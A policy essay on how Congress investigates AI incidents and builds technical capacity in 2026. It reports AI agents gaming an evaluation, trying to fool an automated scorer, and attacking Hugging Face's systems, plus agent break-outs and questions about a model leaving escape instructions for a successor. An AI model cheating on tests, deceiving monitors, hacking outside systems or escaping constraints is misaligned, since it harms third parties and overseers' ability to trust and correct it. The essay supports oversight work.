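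Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. This would have let people with some technical training examine the evidence. An OpenAI spokesman responded to both senators that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

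Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, a day before the deadline. Altman had declined an invitation to testify, Hawley said. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes five witnesses:

- Chris Painter, the president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models
- Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who testified in New York five days later
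- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems

None of them could speak for OpenAI, so the main facts about the attack came from METR. Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat.

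One of these figures doesn't match METR's written review, which puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. Painter may just have been counting different tests, but the discrepancy affects how common the behaviour looks. Twelve hundred is 12 per cent of 10,000 but only 4 per cent of 30,000. A witness from OpenAI could have supplied the right number.

Painter also said that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. The written review describes them mostly as trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. A senator could easily have taken Painter to mean that they were hiding from people. Trying to fool a scorer is still alarming, because the same skills could deceive a person, but it is weaker evidence that the agents intended to escape human control.

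The senators accepted METR's account and argued about what to do. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The disagreement did not follow party lines, and more facts about Hugging Face could not have settled it, because it was about what China would do. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that nobody knew how many such incidents companies had never reported. Incident-reporting bills are meant to supply that information.

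Hawley focused on liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, planned a bill to impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other systems. Liability appeals to a legislature that can't judge the technology, because it leaves the technical questions to courts, which can order a company to produce its records. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI to bar the company's agents from other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

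By early December 2026, neither Hawley nor OpenAI appeared to have made public what the company had given the subcommittee, if anything, so it is unclear whether Altman answered the 16 questions or whether the Senate has seen any record that METR did not see. California's attorney general did subpoena OpenAI (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), but a state prosecutor investigates possible breaches of the law and has no duty to brief Congress on the findings.

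### Reasons for holding back

The companies had some legitimate reasons to limit disclosure. In July OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and a hasty answer might have been wrong, as its first explanation of the agents' motive was. Publishing the agents' raw reasoning could show competitors how OpenAI trains its models, and a detailed log might help someone repeat the attack. METR also omitted the names of some outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the attack. Anthropic had promised further investigation and a review by METR, and could argue that answers should wait for both.

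These are mostly reasons not to publish the records, and much weaker reasons not to show them to a committee, which can take evidence in private, or to outside experts bound to confidentiality. OpenAI had already let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so it evidently thought such an arrangement could be safe. An ongoing investigation is also only a temporary reason to withhold records, and OpenAI published its findings in August.

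The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which called for the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Such an inquiry would have to cover much of what METR had agreed to leave out, including whether the attack was part of a pattern and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Arnold and Llerena wanted a permanent federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony, staff able to examine the AI systems, and the ability to bring in groups like METR. This body would not need the company's consent, but it would have to recruit from the small number of people who understand these systems.

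At the hearing, Kokotajlo proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their incident logs to third parties. Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers inside the companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. Researchers inside OpenAI in May might have heard about the message boards months before Congress did, and could have studied the main model before OpenAI locked it away. But they would work every day beside the people they were judging, so someone other than the company would need to choose and pay them.

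These proposals all assume that investigators can read what the agents were thinking. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a mixture that was not entirely English, which they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn thought that training another model to translate would be a brittle solution. At OpenAI, METR's researchers marked some passages of the agents' reasoning as uncertain in meaning.

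## Closed and classified briefings on AI models in 2026

OpenAI answered House Democrats' questions about Hugging Face by pointing to what it had already published. In private, AI companies talked to members of Congress throughout 2026, mostly about policy and what their newest models could do. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was due to meet the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors (Rabello, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*). In March, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark held a closed session with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios' *AI+ Government*.

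A closed session isn't necessarily a classified one, in which members and cleared staff hear state secrets.

### Briefings on models that can hack

By April, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI was releasing a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages. On 23 April the two companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* cites a committee aide as saying that the briefings covered the risk to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees that week.

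Separate briefings let staff compare the two accounts. But both companies were trying to get federal agencies to use their models, so neither had much reason to tell Congress that the models were less capable than they seemed.

On 13 May Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos. Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy, and Logan Graham, who later testified in New York, presented it. The committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee missed the session, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, and Democrats asked for a classified briefing as well. An aide who attended said the demonstration reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced models. That may be right, but a company hoping to supply those agencies would also want the committee to reach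 that conclusion.

A demonstration can prove that a model is able to find a flaw, but it gives little evidence of how often the model succeeds. If the company chooses the software, a model that succeeds one time in five can look the same as one that succeeds four times in five. The committee could have learned more by asking someone outside Anthropic to plant flaws in 50 programs, mix them with 50 clean ones, and count how many flaws Mythos found and how many false alarms it raised. Researchers had tested ultrasonic inspectors of reactor steel in much the same way.

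General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, briefed Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The two senators therefore heard from someone outside the company. The NSA reportedly had access to Mythos, so its staff could have tried the model on targets of their own choosing. Rudd also had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk and was in a legal dispute with it. Warner gave no details of the briefing.

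In April, other outsiders briefed members on "jailbroken" models, whose safety restrictions someone has bypassed, and showed how such a model could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called the results of briefly questioning a model "very scary". A frightening answer may still be wrong or easy to find with a search engine, and members would have needed an explosives specialist to tell them whether either was true of the answers about bombing.

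A House Oversight subcommittee invited academics and policy researchers as well as AI executives to a roundtable on 16 April. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) records that Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work." Anthropic was then letting only selected customers use Mythos, so most outside experts had no way to test it themselves. (At Bernie Sanders's private briefing in September, by contrast, no AI company was due to speak.)

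Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were each due to visit Warner's office in the last week of July, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plans but wouldn't give the agenda, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Private meetings like these usually leave no transcript. If Altman told Warner anything that OpenAI's August report later contradicted, only the people in the room could have noticed. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter asking Altman for a briefing on the attack, which he was free to decline.

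### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic had released it to the public days earlier. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

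The department offered no public explanation. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic thought the trigger was a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the company disputed how serious this was.

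Anyone with access to Fable and Amazon's instructions could have checked in an afternoon whether Amazon's method worked. Deciding whether the method made Fable dangerous required a technical judgement, which depended partly on what people could already do with other models.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about both on 18 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, many of them about legal authority. In the fourth, the members asked about the technical evaluations behind the order and who had prepared them. In the fifth, they asked whether other public models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability. This was probably their best question, because if a free model could do the same things, taking Fable offline would have protected very little. They wanted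 answers by 26 June and offered to arrange a classified roundtable if necessary.

On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. The episode lasted eighteen days, less time than a committee usually needs to organise a hearing.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce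 Department's model-testing unit.

Kessler said who should have checked, but not when they did so or what they found. A committee could find out by asking CAISI for its assessment of Fable and checking its date. An assessment from before 12 June would support Kessler, while a later one would suggest that the department had acted mainly on Amazon's warning. The assessment might not be on CAISI's website, because officials had told the unit to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised in June.

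### A test that the companies had read

President Trump had signed that executive order on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine powerful models for up to 30 days before their release. Later that month, before the framework was in place, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind.

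At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials reviewed the finished evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and told them it would not be published, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government might test, had already seen a draft and sent in edits, according to Fortune (2026). On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators, including Warner, were still asking the administration what its standards were.

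People briefed on the meeting told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework applied only to closed models, which people cannot download and run themselves. A model also had to have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a company could not be sure whether its model was covered. Semafor also reported industry concern that firms outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

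Officials have a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. A published list of feared abilities might also help an adversary. Neither argument applies to the definition of a covered model or the name of the agency that makes the decision. After officials had shown the document to several companies, it was hard for them to argue that it was too sensitive for a congressional committee. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

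The senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists their nine questions, including whether independent experts could take part in testing. Asking for an annex was sensible because it makes officials separate the secret parts of an answer from the rest, which members can then discuss with anyone.

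### Weaknesses that nobody would name

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and other data private. Three days later, in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said the findings didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

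*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking to the NSA and CAISI since the summer, and that Google was less involved. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

A weakness can be real without being an immediate threat. Suppose an attacker needs 2¹²⁸ steps to find a key, and a discovery reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack is now about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a second discovery reduced the work to 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would need 20 minutes. Anyone judging the danger would want to know the current exponent and how fast it is falling, and neither is public.

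The clearest outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse's statement would be strong support if his staff had worked through the mathematics themselves, but would add much less if they had relied on the NSA's analysis. He is not reported to have said which they did.

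Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat", whereas the American agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. A threat to a few important targets could be immediate without being widespread. It was worth asking officials whether they had chosen the word "widespread" deliberately, and a member of Congress could do so without knowing any cryptography.

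It isn't publicly known whether anyone had briefed Congress. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) reports that eight technology companies joined the government's call to upgrade encryption after private briefings. It quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirming that "we were briefed on something." Neither the companies' joint statement nor VandeHei's article mentions a briefing for members. The intelligence committees may well have had one without the public knowing, because their members could not have announced it, just as they could not discuss the NSA's collection of phone records before 2013.

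### State secrets and company secrets

Government classification and company confidentiality restrict Congress in different ways. The executive branch decides what information to classify. Outside experts need a clearance to read classified information, and anyone who leaks it can go to prison. Company confidentiality rests mostly on employment contracts and trade secret law, which limit what employees can volunteer. But a company normally can't refuse a congressional subpoena because the answer is a trade secret. Once a committee has the material, it can show it to a specialist who has signed a confidentiality agreement and still keep it from the public.

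The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception wouldn't clearly cover a researcher reporting a dangerous discovery that broke no law.

Under a 2009 executive order, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it, so a discovery doesn't automatically become classified when a company tells the NSA about it. An NSA list of military networks that use a weak algorithm would clearly qualify. Mathematics that Anthropic or OpenAI worked out with its own model might not, although the government could argue that its close cooperation with the companies made the mathematics eligible. Neither the companies nor the government has said publicly whether the findings are classified. If they aren't,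 a committee that can't get them from the NSA could still subpoena the companies.

A company may also prefer to brief Congress in a classified session even when its information isn't a state secret. Staff will then assume they can't repeat anything they heard, including the parts an outside expert could have checked. They can avoid this by asking the briefers which statements are classified and why.

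### Checking a dangerous discovery

The case for withholding the cryptographic methods is strong. Banks and hospitals can't replace their systems quickly, and a published method would help criminals and foreign governments attack them in the meantime. Other researchers would know where to look even if they learned only the name of an algorithm. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack. The NSA partly solved the problem by publishing a list of older encryption methods for operators of sensitive networks to remove, so the operators could start work without knowing what was wrong.

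When findings are kept secret, fewer people can find mistakes in them. In April 2024 the computer scientist Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Other researchers found a fatal error in eight days, which they could do only because the whole paper was public. Anthropic also published its findings in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish the details safely because neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings do affect algorithms in use, so a mistake in them would matter more, but far fewer people can check for one.

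Some checks don't require anyone to reveal the method. If the companies had a complete attack, an outside cryptographer could encrypt a random message with a secret key and ask them to read it. A correct answer would show that the attack worked. An attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run is harder to check. The companies could demonstrate it on much smaller keys, but the result might not hold for full-sized ones, so a trusted specialist would have to read the argument. A computer-checked proof would help, though someone would still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real algorithm.

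Anthropic and OpenAI could also protect the record for a later inquiry by each publishing the hash of a full, dated account of what they had found and when they told the government. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. It changes completely if anyone alters a word, and nobody can work backwards from it to the document. A committee that obtained the account years later would know that nobody had rewritten it since the hash was published, though not whether it was true.

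## Technical staff and advisers available to legislatures

If Congress obtained the companies' own account of the cryptographic weaknesses, it would still need people who could understand it. Demand for such people is about to rise because Democrats, who won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections, will gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. Without that power, their members could only write letters to OpenAI about Hugging Face. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

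### The people Congress already has

A member of the House can employ 18 permanent staff, on a budget of roughly $2 million a year that also covers travel, offices and mail, so AI usually goes to an aide who also covers several other subjects. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that aides keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no further direction (Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*).

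Committee staff specialise more than staff in members' offices, but committee investigators tend to be lawyers, as they were in the 737 MAX investigation. In 2016 Travis Moore, who founded the fellowship programme TechCongress, could find only seven people with formal technical training among about 3,500 legislative staff. That count is old, and Moore was raising money to fix the shortage, but even ten times as many would leave most offices without a technically trained staff member.

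The Congressional Research Service, which had about 600 staff and a budget of $136 million in fiscal 2024, answers members' questions in confidence. Its analysts can explain what a safety evaluation is and what outside researchers think of it. They have no power to demand a company's records, so they can't establish whether a particular evaluation was sound.

GAO comes closer to having the right people. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Dodaro (2025) told senators that the team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in a single year. GAO can also lend its specialists to committees. Its budget testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. Three are about generative AI, and none of the titles concerns whether people can keep an AI system under control.

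GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but it generally needs a law, a contract or the company's consent to see a private company's records. It could examine how the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, assessed Anthropic's Fable, but it would generally need one of these to get transcripts from OpenAI.

GAO asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk, but a House bill proposed a 49 per cent cut. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that GAO's head warned this would remove 63 per cent of the staff, end technical assistance to Congress and curtail the science work. Congress eventually froze the appropriation at $812 million, which still means fewer staff because pay and prices keep rising. Even the $860 million that GAO requested for fiscal 2027 would support only 3,210 staff, about 10 per cent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

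### Fellows, and who pays them

Several outside programmes lend scientists and engineers to congressional offices, usually for about a year and at no cost to the office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has done this since 1973. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship are newer and focus on technology.

Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to fund a group of AI fellows placed through AAAS. It also reported that Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which had spent heavily on research into catastrophic AI risk. The obvious worry about the AAAS fellows is that their funders have a commercial interest in AI legislation. Open Philanthropy has a view about which AI dangers matter most, and a member of Congress who hears only from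 Horizon fellows may not realise that other specialists disagree. The programmes say that funders don't direct the fellows' work, which may well be true, but a funder can still influence Congress by choosing what kind of expert to pay for.

Fellows also need a job afterwards, and their most likely employers are AI companies and the groups that campaign about them. This would be true even if Congress paid the fellows, so disclosing the funder solves only part of the problem. Offices could at least keep fellows off any inquiry into a company that pays them. Congress could also ask donors to give to a common fund that it controls. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, but in comments to Transformer he questioned "leaning on the tech private sector to supply brain power" when Congress could hire people.

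A one-year fellowship can also end before an investigation does. The 737 MAX inquiry, for example, lasted 18 months.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members had complained that they depended on executive branch experts to evaluate the executive's own proposals, so they created OTA to give them "early indications" of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

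The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes how the office was governed and how it produced its studies. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, which required seven of the twelve members, so neither party could do this alone. Committee chairs requested most studies. A small staff team then worked with contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts to reviewers, and set out options for Congress without recommending one.

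A full report from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) generally took 18 months to two years. In fiscal 1995, its last full year, OTA had a budget of $21.3 million and a limit of 143 employees, plus contractors. It produced about 750 publications over its lifetime.

In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, a future defence secretary, wrote a background paper for OTA on beam weapons against missiles, including the X-ray laser. He assessed whether such weapons could protect the country, whereas GAO's 1988 report on that laser compared what people at Livermore had said. Carter judged a near-perfect defence so unlikely that it shouldn't guide policy. Experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos disputed the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that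 these three were also unsympathetic to missile defence. Carter's judgement has held up, since the United States never built such a defence, but the paper made OTA enemies who still quoted it years later.

The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 wanted to shrink government and began with Congress's own offices. Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended OTA's funding, praised its "good, solid professionals" but said GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could do the same work. That was doubtful at the time. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, pointed out that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 per cent of GAO's. The House adopted an amendment to move OTA's functions to CRS. A Senate committee objected that the merger would damage CRS, and the transfer never happened.

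A stronger criticism of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that many of its reports arrived after Congress had already decided. Another was that, although its board was balanced between the parties, a minority member who wanted a study had to persuade a committee chair, the board or the director. Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's founding until 1995, so Republicans had some reason to see it as a Democratic think tank, whatever the quality of its work.

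### Attempts to bring it back

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so an appropriation and a new board would be enough to restart it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Duffany reports that the number of co-sponsors for a bill to modernise the office fell from 51 in the Congress that began in 2019 to 31 and then 11. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again and didn't get it.

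On 29 October 2026, five members of Congress, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, led another attempt to set up a Congressional Office of Technology. "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future," said Mark Takano, the bill's main sponsor, in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers for up to a year. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the bill sets no budget, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it. If it fails, its sponsors will have to start again in January.

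GAO says its science team already meets almost any congressional need. This is the old argument that OTA duplicates existing work, but the evidence for it is much better than in 1995. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but no substitute for OTA. Cost is also a difficulty, since OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves, who has studied its revival, thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. The $6 million that supporters keep requesting would pay for only about 22 people at GAO's average cost per employee.

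A cheaper proposal is to make GAO's existing science team permanent. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill offered to members in July 2026, would do this with $13.4 million a year for ten years. GAO spends about $221,000 a year on pay and benefits for each employee, so that sum would cover about 60 people, well short of the current team, and GAO would need to add its own money to keep the rest. A companion draft, the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would provide for a science adviser to direct members to the right expert. The adviser and a deputy would be existing staff, one from GAO and the other from the Congressional Research Service.

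Whichever office Congress chooses will help only if members use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) makes this its main argument about a new Office of Technology Assessment. GAO's experience at the NSA supports the argument, since its desks there stood empty for lack of requests.

### How other parliaments do it

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with donated money and became permanent in 2001. It is best known for four-page briefings that outside experts review before publication. It also takes doctoral students on three-month placements, which research councils and learned societies mostly fund. The briefings help members understand a subject quickly, but the office doesn't investigate companies.

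A Commons committee can appoint a specialist adviser for a particular inquiry. This outside expert suggests witnesses, drafts questions and explains the evidence. A metallurgist in that role in 1974 could have helped members question both Cottrell and the CEGB. The arrangement is quick and cheap, but a committee with one adviser depends heavily on that person's opinions, and in a small field the adviser may have worked for one of the companies.

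Since 1990, the German parliament's technology assessment office has been run by a research institute that is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A parliamentary committee chooses the topics and accepts the finished reports. The office published a study of ChatGPT within six months of the chatbot's launch, so a parliamentary office can be much faster than the US Office of Technology Assessment was, at least when it is working from public information. The European Parliament has a panel of members, set up in 1987, that commissions most of its studies from outside researchers. Neither body was designed to obtain a company's secret records.

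After the Fukushima disaster, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law in late 2011 to create an independent commission. In December it appointed ten members, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. They included a seismologist, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and Mitsuhiko Tanaka, an engineer who had helped design a reactor vessel for Fukushima and later said publicly that he had helped conceal a defect in it. The commission could demand documents and ask the Diet to use its legal powers if anyone refused. It interviewed 1,167 people in about six months and held its main hearings in public.

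The Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade", because the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known of the risks and failed to act. That finding rested on documents and testimony and has held up well. The commission also suspected that the earthquake had damaged a safety system in reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived, which Japan's new nuclear regulator later rejected. The commission had wanted to inspect the equipment, but it gave up the visit after TEPCO said the building was dark. In 2013 it emerged that there had been enough light to work. The commission had experts, money and legal authority, but it still left the equipment unchecked because it accepted TEPCO's claim about the lighting.

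### Whether expert advice changes anything

There is less research on this than the enthusiasm for new offices would suggest. Political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You examined more than 74,000 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018. They found that some kinds of witnesses supplied more analytical information than others, and that committees' choice of witnesses depended partly on political conditions and on the committees' own capacity. The study measured what witnesses said, but couldn't measure whether members believed or remembered it.

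Adam Zelizer ran a field experiment in an American state legislature in which legislative staff briefed a random selection of members on particular bills. The briefed members became more likely to co-sponsor those bills. In related work, Zelizer found that legislators also took cues from colleagues who shared their offices, so a few well-briefed members might influence many others. But co-sponsoring a bill doesn't show that a member understands it, and a lobbyist's misleading briefing might work just as well. The experiment suggests that it matters who briefs legislators, but it doesn't prove that expertise improves laws.

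### What checking an AI claim requires

Legislatures first need people who have trained or tested large models themselves. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked OpenAI whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. To check a "no", someone would have to know where such instructions might be, how OpenAI had searched for them, and whether later models had trained on the same files. A lawyer would struggle to tell whether the search was adequate.

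Congress's specialists also need computers. A company is unlikely to hand over its model because it could be stolen, so the practical approach is for the specialists to write the tests, run them on the company's machines and keep the results. They could rent computing power to test released models. A revived OTA might have difficulty doing this because its 1972 law forbids it to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". That restriction was not written with AI in mind, but a company's lawyers could cite it to oppose testing.

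Some of the work will need security clearances. Since 2021 each senator has been able to have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, but aides to ordinary House members can't get that access. Clearing a new person can take more than six months, so Congress would do better to keep a reserve of cleared specialists than to look for them after an incident.

Insiders need a safe way to reach technical staff and advisers. A bill that Rep. Ted Lieu introduced with Obernolte would support whistleblowers who expose AI risks. But legal protection is of little use if the person who opens the message can't tell a serious technical disclosure from a trivial one. The House's whistleblower office can't accept disclosures, so a technical office would need its own secure way to receive them.

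Finally, the records have to be kept. Destroying documents to obstruct a committee's inquiry is a crime, but a company can usually delete old logs before an inquiry begins. If Anthropic had kept logs for only 60 days, it would have had none left from its earliest break-out, which it didn't notice for about three months. A law could make developers keep agents' logs for two years, in storage that the agents can't alter.

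### Staff and time for one inquiry

Suppose Congress wanted a full investigation of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which would mean reading 1,300 long transcripts and reconstructing the company's internal decisions. The table gives a rough estimate of the work involved, assuming a 35-hour working week and that AI does the first reading, as it did for METR.

| Task | Assumption | Person-weeks |
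|---|---|---|
| Check the AI's reading of the transcripts | 2,000 passages it flagged and 1,000 random ones it didn't, at 15 minutes each | 21 |
| Read emails and internal documents | 100,000 documents at 50 an hour | 57 |
| Interview staff | 40 interviews, each taking two people five days with preparation and notes | 80 |
| Rebuild the test and run the models again | Four engineers for 12 weeks | 48 |
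| Write the report and check it with the company and outside reviewers | Six people for six weeks | 36 |
| Total | | 242 |

Adding 25% for management and delays brings the total to about 300 person-weeks, or 25 weeks for a team of twelve. Around half of the team would need to be technical. A two-month dispute over access would extend the inquiry to about eight months. By comparison, METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI.

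GAO's total budget is about $270,000 per employee, so 300 person-weeks would cost around $1.8 million, assuming a 46-week working year. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models at $400,000, and it could not run the main one, so $1 million for computing seems reasonable. The total is a little under $3 million. Recruiting six good engineers may be harder than finding the money, because they could earn far more at an AI company.

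The estimate depends most on the number of documents. If the company sent 600,000 and the same twelve people had to read them all, they would need just over a year. A well-drafted request for records could save more time than adding several staff.

Checking a sample also has limits. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 1,000 random passages that the AI had called harmless, they can be 95 per cent confident that it missed something in fewer than 3 in 1,000. But 1,300 transcripts, each 2.25 million words long, contain about 2.9 million passages of 1,000 words, so the AI could have missed something in nearly 9,000 of them. The team could give a good account of what most agents did, but it couldn't rule out that some agent had done something worse.

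None of this can be done within the two-week deadline in the bill to revive OTA. Two weeks is enough time to explain a company's report to a member, which is useful, but not to evaluate the report's claims.

### The proposals on the table

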